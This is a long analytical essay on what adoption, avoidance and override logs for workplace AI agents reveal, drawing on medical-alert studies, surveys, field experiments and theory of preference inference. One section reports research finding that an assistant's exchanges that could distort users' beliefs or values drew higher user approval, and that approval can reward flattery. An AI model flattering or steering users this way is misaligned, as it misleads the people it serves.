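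Karen Nanji and colleagues examined more than 157,000 alerts to outpatient providers in the Boston area for a study published in 2014. Providers overrode about 53 percent of them. Of those overrides, 53 percent were appropriate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Alert fatigue, overrides remain a safety threat*. So if we knew only that a provider had overridden an alert, we could guess whether the override was appropriate only slightly better than by chance.

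Nanji's later study, published in 2018, covered three years of alerts at a 793-bed hospital. Doctors there overrode 73 percent of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Becker's Hospital Review reports that about 60 percent of all overrides were appropriate, but only 26.4 percent of those involving the patient's age and 2.2 percent of those involving kidney function were.

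Two other studies looked at particular alerts more closely. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interactions in primary care, and *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about kidney function. The results were very different:

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of reviewed overrides that were appropriate |
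|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 60% | 68% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 29% |

Doctors were usually wrong to override the kidney alerts, but a hospital that judged alerts by how often doctors overrode them would switch those off first. If the reviewed cases were typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 55 percent of all kidney alerts and 19 percent of all interaction alerts. The cases may not have been typical, because the interaction study drew its cases from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often.

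Doctors who received more of the kidney alerts did not seem to judge them any better. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer over three years overrode 70 percent on average, while those who received more overrode 90.5 percent. Overrides by the prescribers who overrode alerts most often were slightly less likely to be appropriate. These prescribers may have stopped reading the alerts, or kidney damage may have appeared too late for them to connect it with the prescription.

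Physicians can also be right to reject nearly all of a tool's alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* chose 20 alerts that physicians frequently overrode. Unusually, its researchers judged cases in which physicians had followed the alert as well as those in which they had overridden it. Only 7.3 percent of the alerts in the 382 cases were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked alerts they expected to be less useful, so the figure doesn't describe the whole system, but physicians had good reason to override these 20 often.

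That study also found that many physicians withdrew an order when the alert appeared and then prescribed the same thing again. The researchers counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override, but a log of clicks would have recorded the withdrawal as acceptance of the software's advice.

The experts may have misjudged some overrides, because they relied on written criteria and medical records, and a doctor may have known something about the patient that wasn't recorded. An inappropriate override also doesn't always cause harm. But these limitations can't easily explain a range from 2.2 percent to 68 percent. An override rate seems to mean different things for different kinds of advice, even among people with years of training who are working in their own field.

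If the same is true of the invoice agent, Ines could be right to replace its freight entries and wrong to replace its tax codes. A single override rate for all her work would count both kinds of replacement together.

### Approval of answers that weaken judgement

Some tools can also affect the judgement people need to evaluate them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for exchanges that might lead users to believe false things, adopt values that weren't their own, or act against their values. In some, Claude scripted a sensitive personal message and the user appeared to send it word for word.

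Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to exchanges with more potential for harm. The GPT-4o update had already shown that user approval can reward flattery. This study suggests that the problem extends beyond one faulty model, although it measured only potential harm and seldom had evidence of what happened to people afterwards.

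Little of this applies to matching invoices. The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than elsewhere, and Ruth has no personal stake in the invoices. It is more relevant when people ask for a verdict at work. A manager who describes only one side of a dispute with a subordinate may get a confident judgement that the subordinate is at fault and a letter ready to send. Only the manager gets to rate that answer, and may rate it highly.

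### Costs that arrive later or fall on someone else

Even a worker with good judgement can't account for a drawback they never see, and some drawbacks appear late. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite research finding that developers later deleted 18 percent of the suggested code they had initially accepted and heavily rewrote another 7 percent. If a developer deletes the code a month later, they may not connect the extra work with the tool. Sergeyuk and colleagues also found in their own logs that AI users switched between contexts more often, a change that the developers they surveyed barely noticed.

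AI tools can also create extra work for their users' coworkers. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,150 US desk workers for *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, asking about AI output that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Forty percent said they had received some in the previous month and had spent almost two hours dealing with each instance.

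Suppose Tomasz saves 30 minutes by having an agent write a report on late payments, and the colleague who receives it spends two hours working out what it means. The department loses an hour and a half overall, but Tomasz will probably use the agent again because it saved him time, and the log will show him as a satisfied user with a completed task.

The survey can't establish how common this is. Recipients may blame AI for bad work that a person wrote, and they may not notice AI's part in good work. Their estimates of lost time are self-reports, and the METR trial gives reason to be wary of self-reports whether or not they favour AI. The coaching company BetterUp, which helped run the survey, sells services to employers, so it has some commercial interest in the problem.

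Usage data from software teams suggest a similar transfer. Michels and colleagues cite data in which teams spent 441 percent more time on code review, and field experiments in which developers completed 26 percent more tasks. The review figure doesn't come from an experiment, so AI may not be responsible for all of the increase. The increase is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that the load on reviewers doubled.

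Acceptance figures don't easily show whether output was good or just unchecked. A survey by the research organisation Epoch AI found that workers used 66 percent of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor revisions. Much of that output may have been good, but some may have gone to colleagues who then had to check it. The survey also found no consistent relationship between how much workers edited and how much time they reported saving.

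An agent can therefore do exactly what its user wants and still harm the team. Tomasz wanted a report he could send by noon, and he got one. Neither he nor the agent misunderstood anything, and asking him whether he was satisfied wouldn't reveal the problem.

### When workers judge well

Workers can judge an agent better when they learn the result quickly, can check it against a clear standard, and have to deal with the consequences if it is wrong. The agent's payments meet all three conditions for Ruth, since a supplier will call if a payment is wrong, the invoice shows the right amount, and she has to fix the mistake.

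The agent's freight postings meet none of these conditions. If she never hears about the errors, she is as likely to keep using an agent that misposts freight as one that doesn't, so her continued use is no evidence of whether it posts freight correctly, however experienced she is and however free she is to stop using it.

These conditions have to apply to the specific question an employer wants to answer. METR's developers could find out quickly whether their code worked, and reviewers held it to a high standard, so they were well placed to judge whether a finished change was good enough. But they had no such check on whether AI had made them faster. Similarly, Ruth may know that the agent's payments are correct and still be wrong about how much time it saves her. To judge that, she would need to time herself processing comparable invoices by hand. The finance director would learn more about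 the freight postings by asking the colleague who reconciles them.

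## Whether avoidance is about the agent or about the job

A worker who is free to choose and judges the agent correctly may still avoid it because of what it does to their job. Suppose the finance director had to ask Tomasz which suppliers could wait another week for payment before the invoice agent was introduced. The agent now records every due date in a log that the director can search. It does exactly what Tomasz asks, but each time he uses it, the director needs him a little less. If he stops using it for that reason, improving its invoice matching won't change his mind.

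### Three explanations of resistance

Markus (1980), in *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, describes a similar case at a large chemical and energy company. Divisional accountants kept their own records and sent summaries to head office, so they could account for anything unusual before others saw it. In January 1975 the company began introducing a financial information system, FIS, that stored every transaction in one database. The divisional accountants still had to enter the data, but corporate accountants now controlled it and could examine any division's figures whenever they liked.

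The corporate accountants were delighted with FIS, but many of the divisional accountants wanted to replace it. One division kept its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, which doubled the work of recording data, until somebody took the ledgers away. A usage log would have shown that division as an active user throughout.

Markus published a better-known version of the study in 1983. *The Legacy of "Power and Politics" in Disciplinary Discourse* (Hansen, Lyytinen and Markus, 2006) summarises that article as comparing three explanations of why people resist a system. The cause may be the people, who might dislike change or think in ways that don't suit the software. It may be the system, which might be badly designed or hard to use. Or it may be how the system's design interacts with the organisation, especially with who holds power there. On this last view, people resist a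 system that would reduce their power and welcome one that would increase it.

The explanations predict different results if the company changes something:

| Cause of resistance | If the company repairs the system | If other people take over the job |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Resistance continues | Resistance falls |
| The system | Resistance falls | Resistance continues |
| The system's effect on power | Resistance continues | Resistance continues |

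By March 1978 the company had moved FIS to a larger computer, reduced its downtime and simplified data entry. A year later the divisional accountants were still resisting it. According to LibreTexts' *Positivist Case Research Exemplar*, the company also moved accountants in and out of the resistant divisions, but resistance persisted and sometimes grew. One accountant who had helped design FIS and championed it at head office turned against it after moving to a divisional controller's office.

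That accountant's change of mind is strong evidence against blaming personality. The evidence against blaming the system is weaker, because the repairs may not have fixed what mattered most to the divisions. Their accountants had complained that FIS could produce profit reports only if they entered each transaction under one of a thousand commodity codes. Their own system already produced these reports with no extra work. If FIS still couldn't match it in 1979, they had a practical reason to keep objecting. Markus interprets the dispute over profit reports as a dispute over power, but it may have been about both power and the reports themselves.

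LibreTexts also notes that Markus didn't test the power explanation directly but supported it partly by rejecting the other two. Markus calls the evidence from her two cases "little more than suggestive".

Her second case shows that use can also rise for reasons unrelated to the system's quality. Production controllers at a factory refused to use a new planning system, saying that it lacked a report they needed. Headquarters had the report added in early 1978, but the controllers still didn't use the system. A year later, three of the four had begun using its scheduling feature. They had been able to plan production in their heads during a slump, and had held out partly because they hoped to get more staff and influence. When orders picked up, they could no longer keep track of everything without the system. Headquarters took the credit, which annoyed one controller.

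A finance director could make the same mistake with the invoice agent. If the clerks start using it in the busy final month of the year, just after an update, the director may credit the update when the clerks actually turned to the agent because they had more invoices to process.

### What a survey counted as sabotage

Markus could spend time finding out why a few dozen people resisted, but employers today are more likely to see survey figures. In April 2026, Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence published a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers in the US, the UK and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that 29 percent of employees, and 44 percent of Gen Z employees, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy.

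"Sabotage" included refusing to use AI tools, and deliberately producing poor work or tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. It also included using an unapproved AI tool and putting confidential company information into a public one. Employees who do bad work to discredit AI presumably want less of it, but those who use a forbidden chatbot want AI enough to break a rule. Because the 29 percent combines both groups, it can't be used to estimate how many employees were resisting AI.

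The headline of Angelo's article attributes the sabotage to fear of losing jobs, but only 30 percent of the employees who admitted to sabotage gave that reason, or less than 9 percent of all employees. Another 28 percent cited security risks, 26 percent thought AI diminished their creativity or value, and 26 percent blamed their company's poor AI strategy. An employee could have any of these concerns about an agent that followed every instruction. Complaints about the tools themselves appear elsewhere in the results. Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds* mentions workers who said that AI made their jobs more complicated, and employees who pretended to use AI systems, as some do when they have a usage target.

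Writer has a commercial interest in these results, because a company that blames its staff or its strategy for slow adoption has less reason to blame the software. Some employees may also have hidden their refusal to use AI, since 60 percent of the executives surveyed said they were considering cutting staff who refused to adopt it.

The much larger Gallup survey described earlier is a better guide to ordinary non-use, because Gallup asked people for their reasons without calling their behaviour sabotage. Doubt about AI's usefulness was again only one of several common reasons.

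### The price of being seen to use AI

Some workers avoid an agent that they think would help them, because they worry about what their colleagues might think. PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price* reports that Jessica Reif, a doctoral researcher at Duke University, began studying this after employees at several organisations told her that they hesitated to use AI at work. They were worried about the social consequences of using it, not the quality of its output.

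*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People who used AI at work expected others to judge them more harshly for it, and others did. A poster on three of the experiments, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), describes the comparisons. In the first, employees expected to seem lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, participants rated employees who used AI worse on all three traits than employees who got other help or none. In the third, participants had a financial reason to hire well, and those who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

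eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* reports that the penalty shrank in the hiring scenario when AI was useful for the task or when the manager used AI. Two departments could therefore use the same agent at different rates because only one has a manager who uses AI.

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical code and varied only what they were told about how the engineer wrote it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average, a difference that worse work can't explain. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, so an employer that sees lower use in these groups shouldn't assume that the tool suits them less well.

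Customers may penalise AI use too. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people assessed advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They were less willing to book an appointment with doctors who said they used AI than with doctors who said they never did, and they rated the doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent.

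Participants in experiments like these judge strangers from short descriptions. Ruth's colleagues have seen years of her work, so they may care much less about how she does it. But a clerk who depends on her colleagues could lose their help as well as their good opinion. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people were less inclined to help a colleague who worked with AI. If Ines needs advice from the other clerks on difficult suppliers, she might reasonably avoid an agent even if it would save her half an hour a day.

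Such a penalty discourages the use of good and bad agents alike, so avoidance is weaker evidence against an agent. It can also make use harder to see. *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, warns that the penalty can lead employees to hide their use of AI altogether.

### Avoiding the company's agent and using another

Graham, who has never opened the invoice agent, may be copying invoices into a chatbot on his own phone. The company's log would look the same if he typed every entry by hand, but the two cases have very different implications.

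Suppose a company has 100 clerks, of whom 30 would avoid any AI out of fear, principle or habit. The other 70 are happy to use AI and will choose either the company's agent or an AI tool of their own. Of these 70, 7 choose their own tool if the company's agent suits the work, and 35 do if it doesn't.

| Clerks who | If the agent suits the work | If it doesn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
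| Use no AI | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Use their own AI instead | 7 | 35 | 5 |
| Appear in the log as non-users | 37 | 65 | About 1.8 |

With these invented numbers, a clerk who uses no AI is no evidence against the agent, while one who uses another AI tool is quite strong evidence. The log combines the two groups, so any one non-user is only weak evidence. In practice, a bad agent would also drive some clerks back to typing, so a clerk who uses no AI would be some evidence against it. That evidence would still usually be weaker than a switch to another AI tool. A clerk who has switched can't be avoiding AI in general, so fear of automation, ethical objections and attachment to the old entry screen are poor explanations for avoiding the agent.

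The evidence is stronger still if the clerk has tried the company's agent. Graham's use of a chatbot shows that he wants AI, but he has never opened the company's agent, so he can't have compared the two. If Tomasz used the agent three times and then went back to a chatbot he pays for himself, he has compared them and prefers the chatbot enough to pay for it.

Even then, he may prefer his chatbot because it is faster or more familiar, rather than because the agent misunderstands him. He may also want to hide from his manager how much help he needs, in which case he would avoid any tool the company monitors, however good it was. An engineer who openly asks for a rival product, as some at Amazon did with Claude Code, is less likely to have that motive.

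The company may also have good reasons for the restrictions that make its agent less attractive. Perhaps the agent refuses to send suppliers' bank details to an outside service, and the chatbot accepts them. Tomasz finishes sooner by using the chatbot, but the company and its suppliers bear the risk of a leak. His choice is good evidence of which tool he finds more convenient, but it doesn't reliably show which one the company should allow.

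### Agents that work for the employer

The agent discussed so far does tasks for the clerks. Some workplace systems instead tell workers what to do, and workers may have reason to avoid such a system even if it works perfectly.

Lee and colleagues found that the systems their interviewees used played three roles. In healthcare, they were assistants, offering suggestions to clinicians who made the final decision. In banking, they were arbiters, making loan decisions that staff had to explain to customers. In management, they were managers, setting schedules or making recommendations that staff were expected to follow. Most were scheduling, lending and decision-support systems rather than agents, but an agent could play any of these roles.

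An override means something different in each role. Clinicians were supposed to evaluate the software's suggestions and reject some of them, so overriding it was an ordinary part of their job. A recruiting director whose company expected staff to start from the AI's recommendation had to justify any departure from it to the team. People in that position will probably let small disagreements pass, so an override from them suggests a stronger objection than one from a clinician. Bank staff had few ways to object. Some thought the software misjudged customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical emergency or a natural disaster, but they had little opportunity to record the exception, so a low override rate there wouldn't show that they agreed with the decisions.

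The clearest resistance came from workers scheduled by software. One worker at a restaurant chain said someone would come in to check whether staff were following the system. Staff would follow it for a while, but "eventually, we just go back to what we want". The worker also wondered why the same colleague was always assigned to the bar, and suspected that the software favoured faster staff.

If the employer wanted the fastest person at the bar, the software was following its instructions correctly, and the workers' avoidance correctly indicated a conflict between their interests and the employer's. A more accurate scheduler might make that conflict worse. But the workers couldn't see the rule behind the assignments, so they couldn't tell whether the cause was a policy they disliked or a mistake in the software. A manager who saw only their non-compliance couldn't tell either.

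Workers' interests may also conflict with each other. A supply chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that when people ignore the system's output, "it breaks everything for everyone else". Someone who swaps an unpleasant task for a better one may leave the unpleasant one to a colleague, so a conflict of interests doesn't automatically justify avoiding the system.

Less dramatic conflicts arise when one group does the work and another gets the benefit. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 warning that shared software often fails when the people who enter the data don't benefit from it. At Markus's chemical company, the divisional accountants did the typing and head office got the analysis. The accountants could have resented that even if they hadn't cared about power. Similarly, a clerk might ignore an invoice agent that asks for a written reason after every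 correction if the reasons help only the vendor.

Hu and colleagues studied a more personal kind of employer's agent, which stands in for a particular manager. It might imitate the manager's voice and appearance, attend meetings and approve routine requests. In six workshops, 13 managers and 10 workers wrote and discussed stories about working with such agents. Participants saw advantages, including quicker answers when a manager was away and a safer way for workers to make requests they might not dare to make in person. They also worried about who would be accountable for the agent's actions and about losing trust and informal contact.

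One worker expected to pay less attention to an agent than to the manager. If the agent was presenting results, the worker said, "I'll just leave it on in the background", as in a video meeting with the camera and microphone off. An attendance record would count that person as present. The participants were imagining these agents, so their stories can't show what workers would do with real ones. But the stories suggest that workers may avoid an agent because they want their manager's attention, which they won't get from an agent even if it answers exactly as the manager would. Better engineering might not remove that reason for avoidance.

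### How an average can hide opposite reactions

Workers also differ in how they see themselves, and the same change to an agent can attract some and put off others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested what happens when an AI system sometimes withholds its advice. The analysis covered 455 people recruited online, who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

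The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the AI. One gave advice on every decision. The other was described as advising only when its input was likely to help, but it actually withheld advice on two of the first six decisions, which the researchers chose at random. On the last two decisions, both versions gave advice in the same way, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option. Neither version gave more accurate advice, because each question had two good answers and the AI always recommended one of them.

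| Participants | Accepted advice from the AI that always advised | Accepted advice from the AI that sometimes withheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highest (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts accepted more advice when the AI sometimes held back, while everyone else accepted slightly less. The others' decrease could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. If each version had the same mix of participants as the whole sample, the overall acceptance rate would be 64.5 percent for the first version and 64.4 percent for the second. Someone who saw only those averages would conclude that withholding advice had made no difference.

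People's view of their own expertise predicted how they reacted to the two versions, but their actual accuracy before seeing the advice didn't. The paper attributes the self-described experts' reaction to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's opinion against their own, and they reported less mental effort with the version that held back. But in the paper's statistical model, that difference in effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose, so most of the rise is still unexplained.

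The experts' acceptance also seemed to decline over time when the AI always advised. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from about 57 percent to 41 percent during the session, although the advice was sound throughout and nobody learned whether their answers were right. The numbers are small, so the decline could be chance. If it is real, a company's most confident staff could gradually stop using an agent that had never given them a bad answer.

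The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and the participants had no jobs at stake, so the percentages won't carry over to an accounts department. The same kind of split could still occur there. If the finance director had the invoice agent comment only on unusual invoices, Ines might accept more of its suggestions, while a newly hired clerk who had relied on its reassurance might accept fewer. The department's overall acceptance rate could stay the same.

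## How to test what an adoption or avoidance figure means

Pressure from a manager, a mistaken belief and fear for one's job can each produce the same usage log as a bad agent. No amount of recorded behaviour, even every click from every clerk for a year, is enough by itself to tell these causes apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The paper is about machines that try to work out what people want by watching them, but a manager with a dashboard has the same problem.

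### Why a longer log doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann treat behaviour as the product of two things that an observer can't see:

behaviour = planner(goal)

The goal is what the person wants. The planner is whatever turns the goal into actions, including the person's skills, habits and mistakes. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the goal is.

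Suppose Ines retypes the agent's freight entries every day. Four explanations would fit the log. She may want freight in the right account and be able to tell when it isn't there, as most people would assume. She may want that but be wrong about the entries. She may want to remain the person whose judgement the department relies on, and retyping may be a sensible way to do so. She may even want the accounts to be wrong, but mistakenly correct them every time. Another year of logs wouldn't show which explanation is right, because all four lead to the same keystrokes.

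Armstrong and Mindermann show that the last explanation, though absurd, can't be rejected as too complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner, so the opposite is barely more complex. An explanation in which people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation is longer, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates.

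People still often agree about what their colleagues want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these "normative assumptions". One is revealed preference, which the paper describes as acceptable in many cases but easy to take too far, since someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

To choose between the explanations, the finance director needs an assumption and relevant data. Everyone in the department can agree that freight belongs in the freight account. If the director assumes that Ines wants this too, an accountant can check her corrections. If they are right, the agent probably has a fault. If the agent's entries were right, Ines is mistaken or wants something else, and the director could ask her or change who signs for the postings. An experiment only produces more behaviour to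 interpret, so it still requires assumptions, but they can be more plausible ones.

*System-2 Recommenders*, by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, proves that, under certain conditions, the timing of return visits to a platform reveals how useful people find its content. Besides some technical conditions, the result depends heavily on the assumption that an impulsive visit raises the chance of a return only briefly, while a useful visit raises it for longer. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data, and its model leaves out long-term addiction. The method would also give the wrong answer for a clerk who opens the agent every morning because her manager expects it, since her visits would look like those of someone who found it useful.

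### A thousand tasks

An invented example shows how much the meaning of avoidance depends on workers' circumstances. A company offers an agent for 1,000 tasks. The agent is a bad fit for 300 of them, meaning the worker would be better served by doing the task another way. Only the workers' situation changes across the three cases below.

When workers choose freely, they avoid the agent on 60 percent of the bad fits and 20 percent of the good ones. When they fear for their jobs, the rates are 65 and 45 percent. Under a mandate, the rates are 10 and 8 percent.

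| Situation | Tasks avoided | Bad fits among them | Likelihood ratio | Share of avoided tasks that are bad fits | Share of used tasks that are bad fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 320 | 180 | 3 | 56% | 18% |
| Fear of job loss | 510 | 195 | 1.44 | 38% | 21% |
| Mandate | 86 | 30 | 1.25 | 35% | 30% |

A manager who picked a task at random would have a 30 percent chance of finding a bad fit. When workers choose freely, the chance rises to 56 percent for a task that a worker avoided, so avoided tasks are a good place to look for problems. It rises to only 38 percent when workers fear losing their jobs, and to 35 percent under the mandate.

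The mandate also cuts avoidance from 32 percent of tasks to less than 9 percent, but workers now use the agent on 270 of the 300 tasks for which it is a bad fit, compared with 120 when they were free to choose. Low avoidance here doesn't show that the agent suits the work, because the tasks on which workers use it are almost as likely to be bad fits as tasks picked at random.

In practice, the manager would see only the number of avoided tasks. That number would also be 320 if the agent were a bad fit for just 100 tasks and workers avoided it on 68 percent of those and 28 percent of the rest. The manager couldn't tell from the log whether the agent was this much better one or the original. "Bad fit" also includes tasks where the agent is slow or awkward, so even the 56 percent isn't the share of avoided tasks on which the agent misunderstood what the worker wanted.

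### Seven tests

Several tests can supply what the log lacks:

| Test | What it helps to separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give access to a random group | The agent's effects from differences between the people who choose it | Months of waiting, and enough workers to compare |
| Ease a usage target | Use that workers want from use that the target produced | Some useful practice may stop too |
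| Have experts review tasks blind | Justified avoidance from mistaken avoidance | Hours of skilled work |
| Ask for a reason at each override | Misread requests from poor work and unrelated objections | Interruptions |
| Find out what payment workers would need to give the agent up | Use that workers value from use they hardly care about | The payments, and work done without the agent |
| Observe work off the log | Real non-use from workarounds and rival tools | Observers' time and workers' privacy |
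| Repair a suspected fault | Faults in the agent from objections to what it does to the job | Engineering time, possibly spent on the wrong fault |

### Giving access at random

In January 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired customer support workers, chosen at random. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Generative AI in Action*. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestion. Over four weeks, 17.9 percent of workers with access never used the assistant and 6.2 percent used it in every chat.

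Access raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Because that average includes chats in which workers ignored the assistant, the researchers also estimated the effect of using it. Their method amounts to

effect of use = effect of access / increase in use caused by access

The estimated effect was 0.184 points for a worker who went from never using the assistant to always using it. This estimate applies to workers whose use rose because they got access. It assumes that the assistant has no effect on workers who ignore it, and the researchers found no significant effect among those who never used it. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have understated the assistant's effect, because workers with lower ratings used it more.

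The workers who avoided the assistant most seem to have had good reason. Those in the top fifth by earlier customer ratings used it at a rate of 18.3 percent, compared with 39.3 percent in the bottom fifth. Access raised the bottom group's ratings by 0.81 points and lowered the top group's by 0.28. The top group's customers also came back slightly more often with the same problem. I would treat the sizes of these changes with some caution, because people selected for an unusually good month tend to do worse in the next one anyway. The estimates are sound only if the comparison with equally rated workers who lacked access removes this tendency.

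The assistant's diagnosis matched the problem that the worker finally recorded about as often for the top group as for the bottom one, so it would still have been a mistake to conclude that the assistant misunderstood the top workers' customers. When the top workers used the assistant, they divided their attention differently, spending more time away in other chats and replying more slowly. Ni and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but if they are right, better diagnoses wouldn't have solved the problem.

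Alibaba also ran an experiment with an agent that handled whole chats itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 302 of 647 workers supervised the agent on standardised problems in August 2024, while the others handled every chat themselves. The agent shortened chats, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat it could handle.

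Either the worker or the monitoring software could start a handover to the worker, so a count of handovers would combine workers' decisions with automatic triggers. Handovers that workers started limited the fall in quality, while those that the software triggered after customers had become upset were less effective. For the kinds of chat the agent handled, Alibaba paid workers by volume no matter who resolved the problem, so workers had little financial reason to step in. A low handover rate could therefore have reflected either good performance by the agent or this weak incentive.

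Randomly assigning access to an AI tool can also mislead if the comparison group can use other AI tools. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 workers at 56 firms, most of whom could also use tools such as ChatGPT. The experiment therefore measured what Copilot added to those tools, which may be much less than the value of AI. One firm's result may also not apply to another. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found that use varied widely between firms, even though all of them were large and had wanted to adopt Copilot early.

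Smaller employers may not be able to run such an experiment. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) describes the logistical cost as extraordinary and notes that mostly large, well-resourced firms take part. It proposes simulating the workforce first to narrow down the options. Simulation might help employers choose what to test, but someone still has to check the predicted reactions to an agent against those of real clerks.

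### Easing the pressure

When the medical-device company halved its query target, most of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. Gong and colleagues describe the change as a way to identify which use the stronger pressure had sustained. Another employer could copy the staggered start by lowering the target in some departments a few months before others.

Workers can keep aiming for an old target after their employer drops it. Under the quota of 100, a small cluster of monthly totals stayed near 200, possibly because some employees still treated the old target as a benchmark. An employer that measures too soon could therefore mistake leftover compliance for real demand. The test also can't show whether the remaining use is wise, since workers may choose to keep using an agent that slows them down.

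### Reviewing tasks and asking for reasons

Expert review can measure how often workers are right to use or avoid the agent. The reviewers need a sample that includes both tasks on which workers used the agent and tasks on which they avoided it, and the reviewers shouldn't know which are which. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees that an experienced clerk rejected an entry may go looking for something wrong with it.

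If experts reviewed 100 avoided tasks and 100 used tasks from the free-choice case above, they should find about 56 bad fits among the avoided tasks and 18 among the used ones. Scaled up to all 320 avoided and 680 used tasks, that gives about 300 bad fits in total. It also shows that workers avoided about 60 percent of the bad fits and 20 percent of the good ones, which couldn't be calculated from the log alone. Under the mandate, the experts would find bad fits in about 35 percent of avoided tasks and 30 percent of used tasks, and samples of this size couldn't reliably detect so small a difference.

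The reviews of medication alerts described earlier assessed real overrides, and one also assessed alerts that physicians had followed. Gong and colleagues' method for classifying queries was closer to a blind review, because the language model was given each query and the employee's job but not the date, the target in force or the employee's results. But the model classified only whether a query was related to work, which is much easier than judging whether an agent served someone well.

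Avoided tasks are harder to review because the agent produced nothing to judge. The company would have to run the agent on those tasks afterwards, giving it only the information available at the time. At 15 minutes a task, reviewing 200 tasks would take 50 hours. The reviewers may also lack something the clerk knew, such as what a supplier said by phone that morning.

A short prompt after an override could fill that gap by letting Ines choose between "it misunderstood what I asked", "it made a mistake" and "I prefer to do this myself". But a stated reason can reveal little. In the hospital barcode logs, most nurses who overrode a medication scan reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan. Clerks are also unlikely to tell their employer that they fear being replaced. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, so a clerk's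 explanation isn't a direct measure of her goals.

A compulsory prompt also makes overriding more work, so clerks may let small errors through to avoid the prompt. Asking about one override in 20, chosen at random, would reduce that problem. The company should ask about some accepted entries too, because clerks may accept an entry when they don't have time to check it.

### What workers would need to give the agent up

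Economists often measure the value of a free product by asking what payment people would need to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 US users of AI tools in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The shares who refused at each amount form a demand curve.

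About half of users would have accepted $11 to stop using the tools. The mean was $124.50 because a minority valued the tools very highly, and 12 percent refused even $500. The median valuation was about $37 higher among regular users than among infrequent users, and people who used AI for work valued it about $9 more than those who didn't. Frequent use is therefore some evidence of value, at least among people who mostly choose their own tools. But someone who would stop for $5 and someone who would refuse $500 each add one to a count of active users.

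The number of users can also rise while the value to each one falls. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimated that the total value to US users had grown to $183 billion a year, from $172 billion in March, although the average user valued the tools slightly less.

These answers were hypothetical, so people had no strong reason to name an honest price. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gave participants such a reason. They bid for the chance to do a task with an AI tool and earn 50 cents if they succeeded. A computer then drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the tool and paid the drawn price rather than their own bid. Participants therefore did best by bidding what the chance was worth to them, since a lower bid could lose them a good deal and a higher one could make them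 overpay.

An employer could reverse this method. Ruth would name the smallest payment she would accept to work without the agent for a week, and a computer would pick an offer at random. If the offer was at least as high as her figure, she would receive the offered amount and lose access to the agent for that week. She would need an exemption from any usage target, or her figure would also reflect the consequences of missing it.

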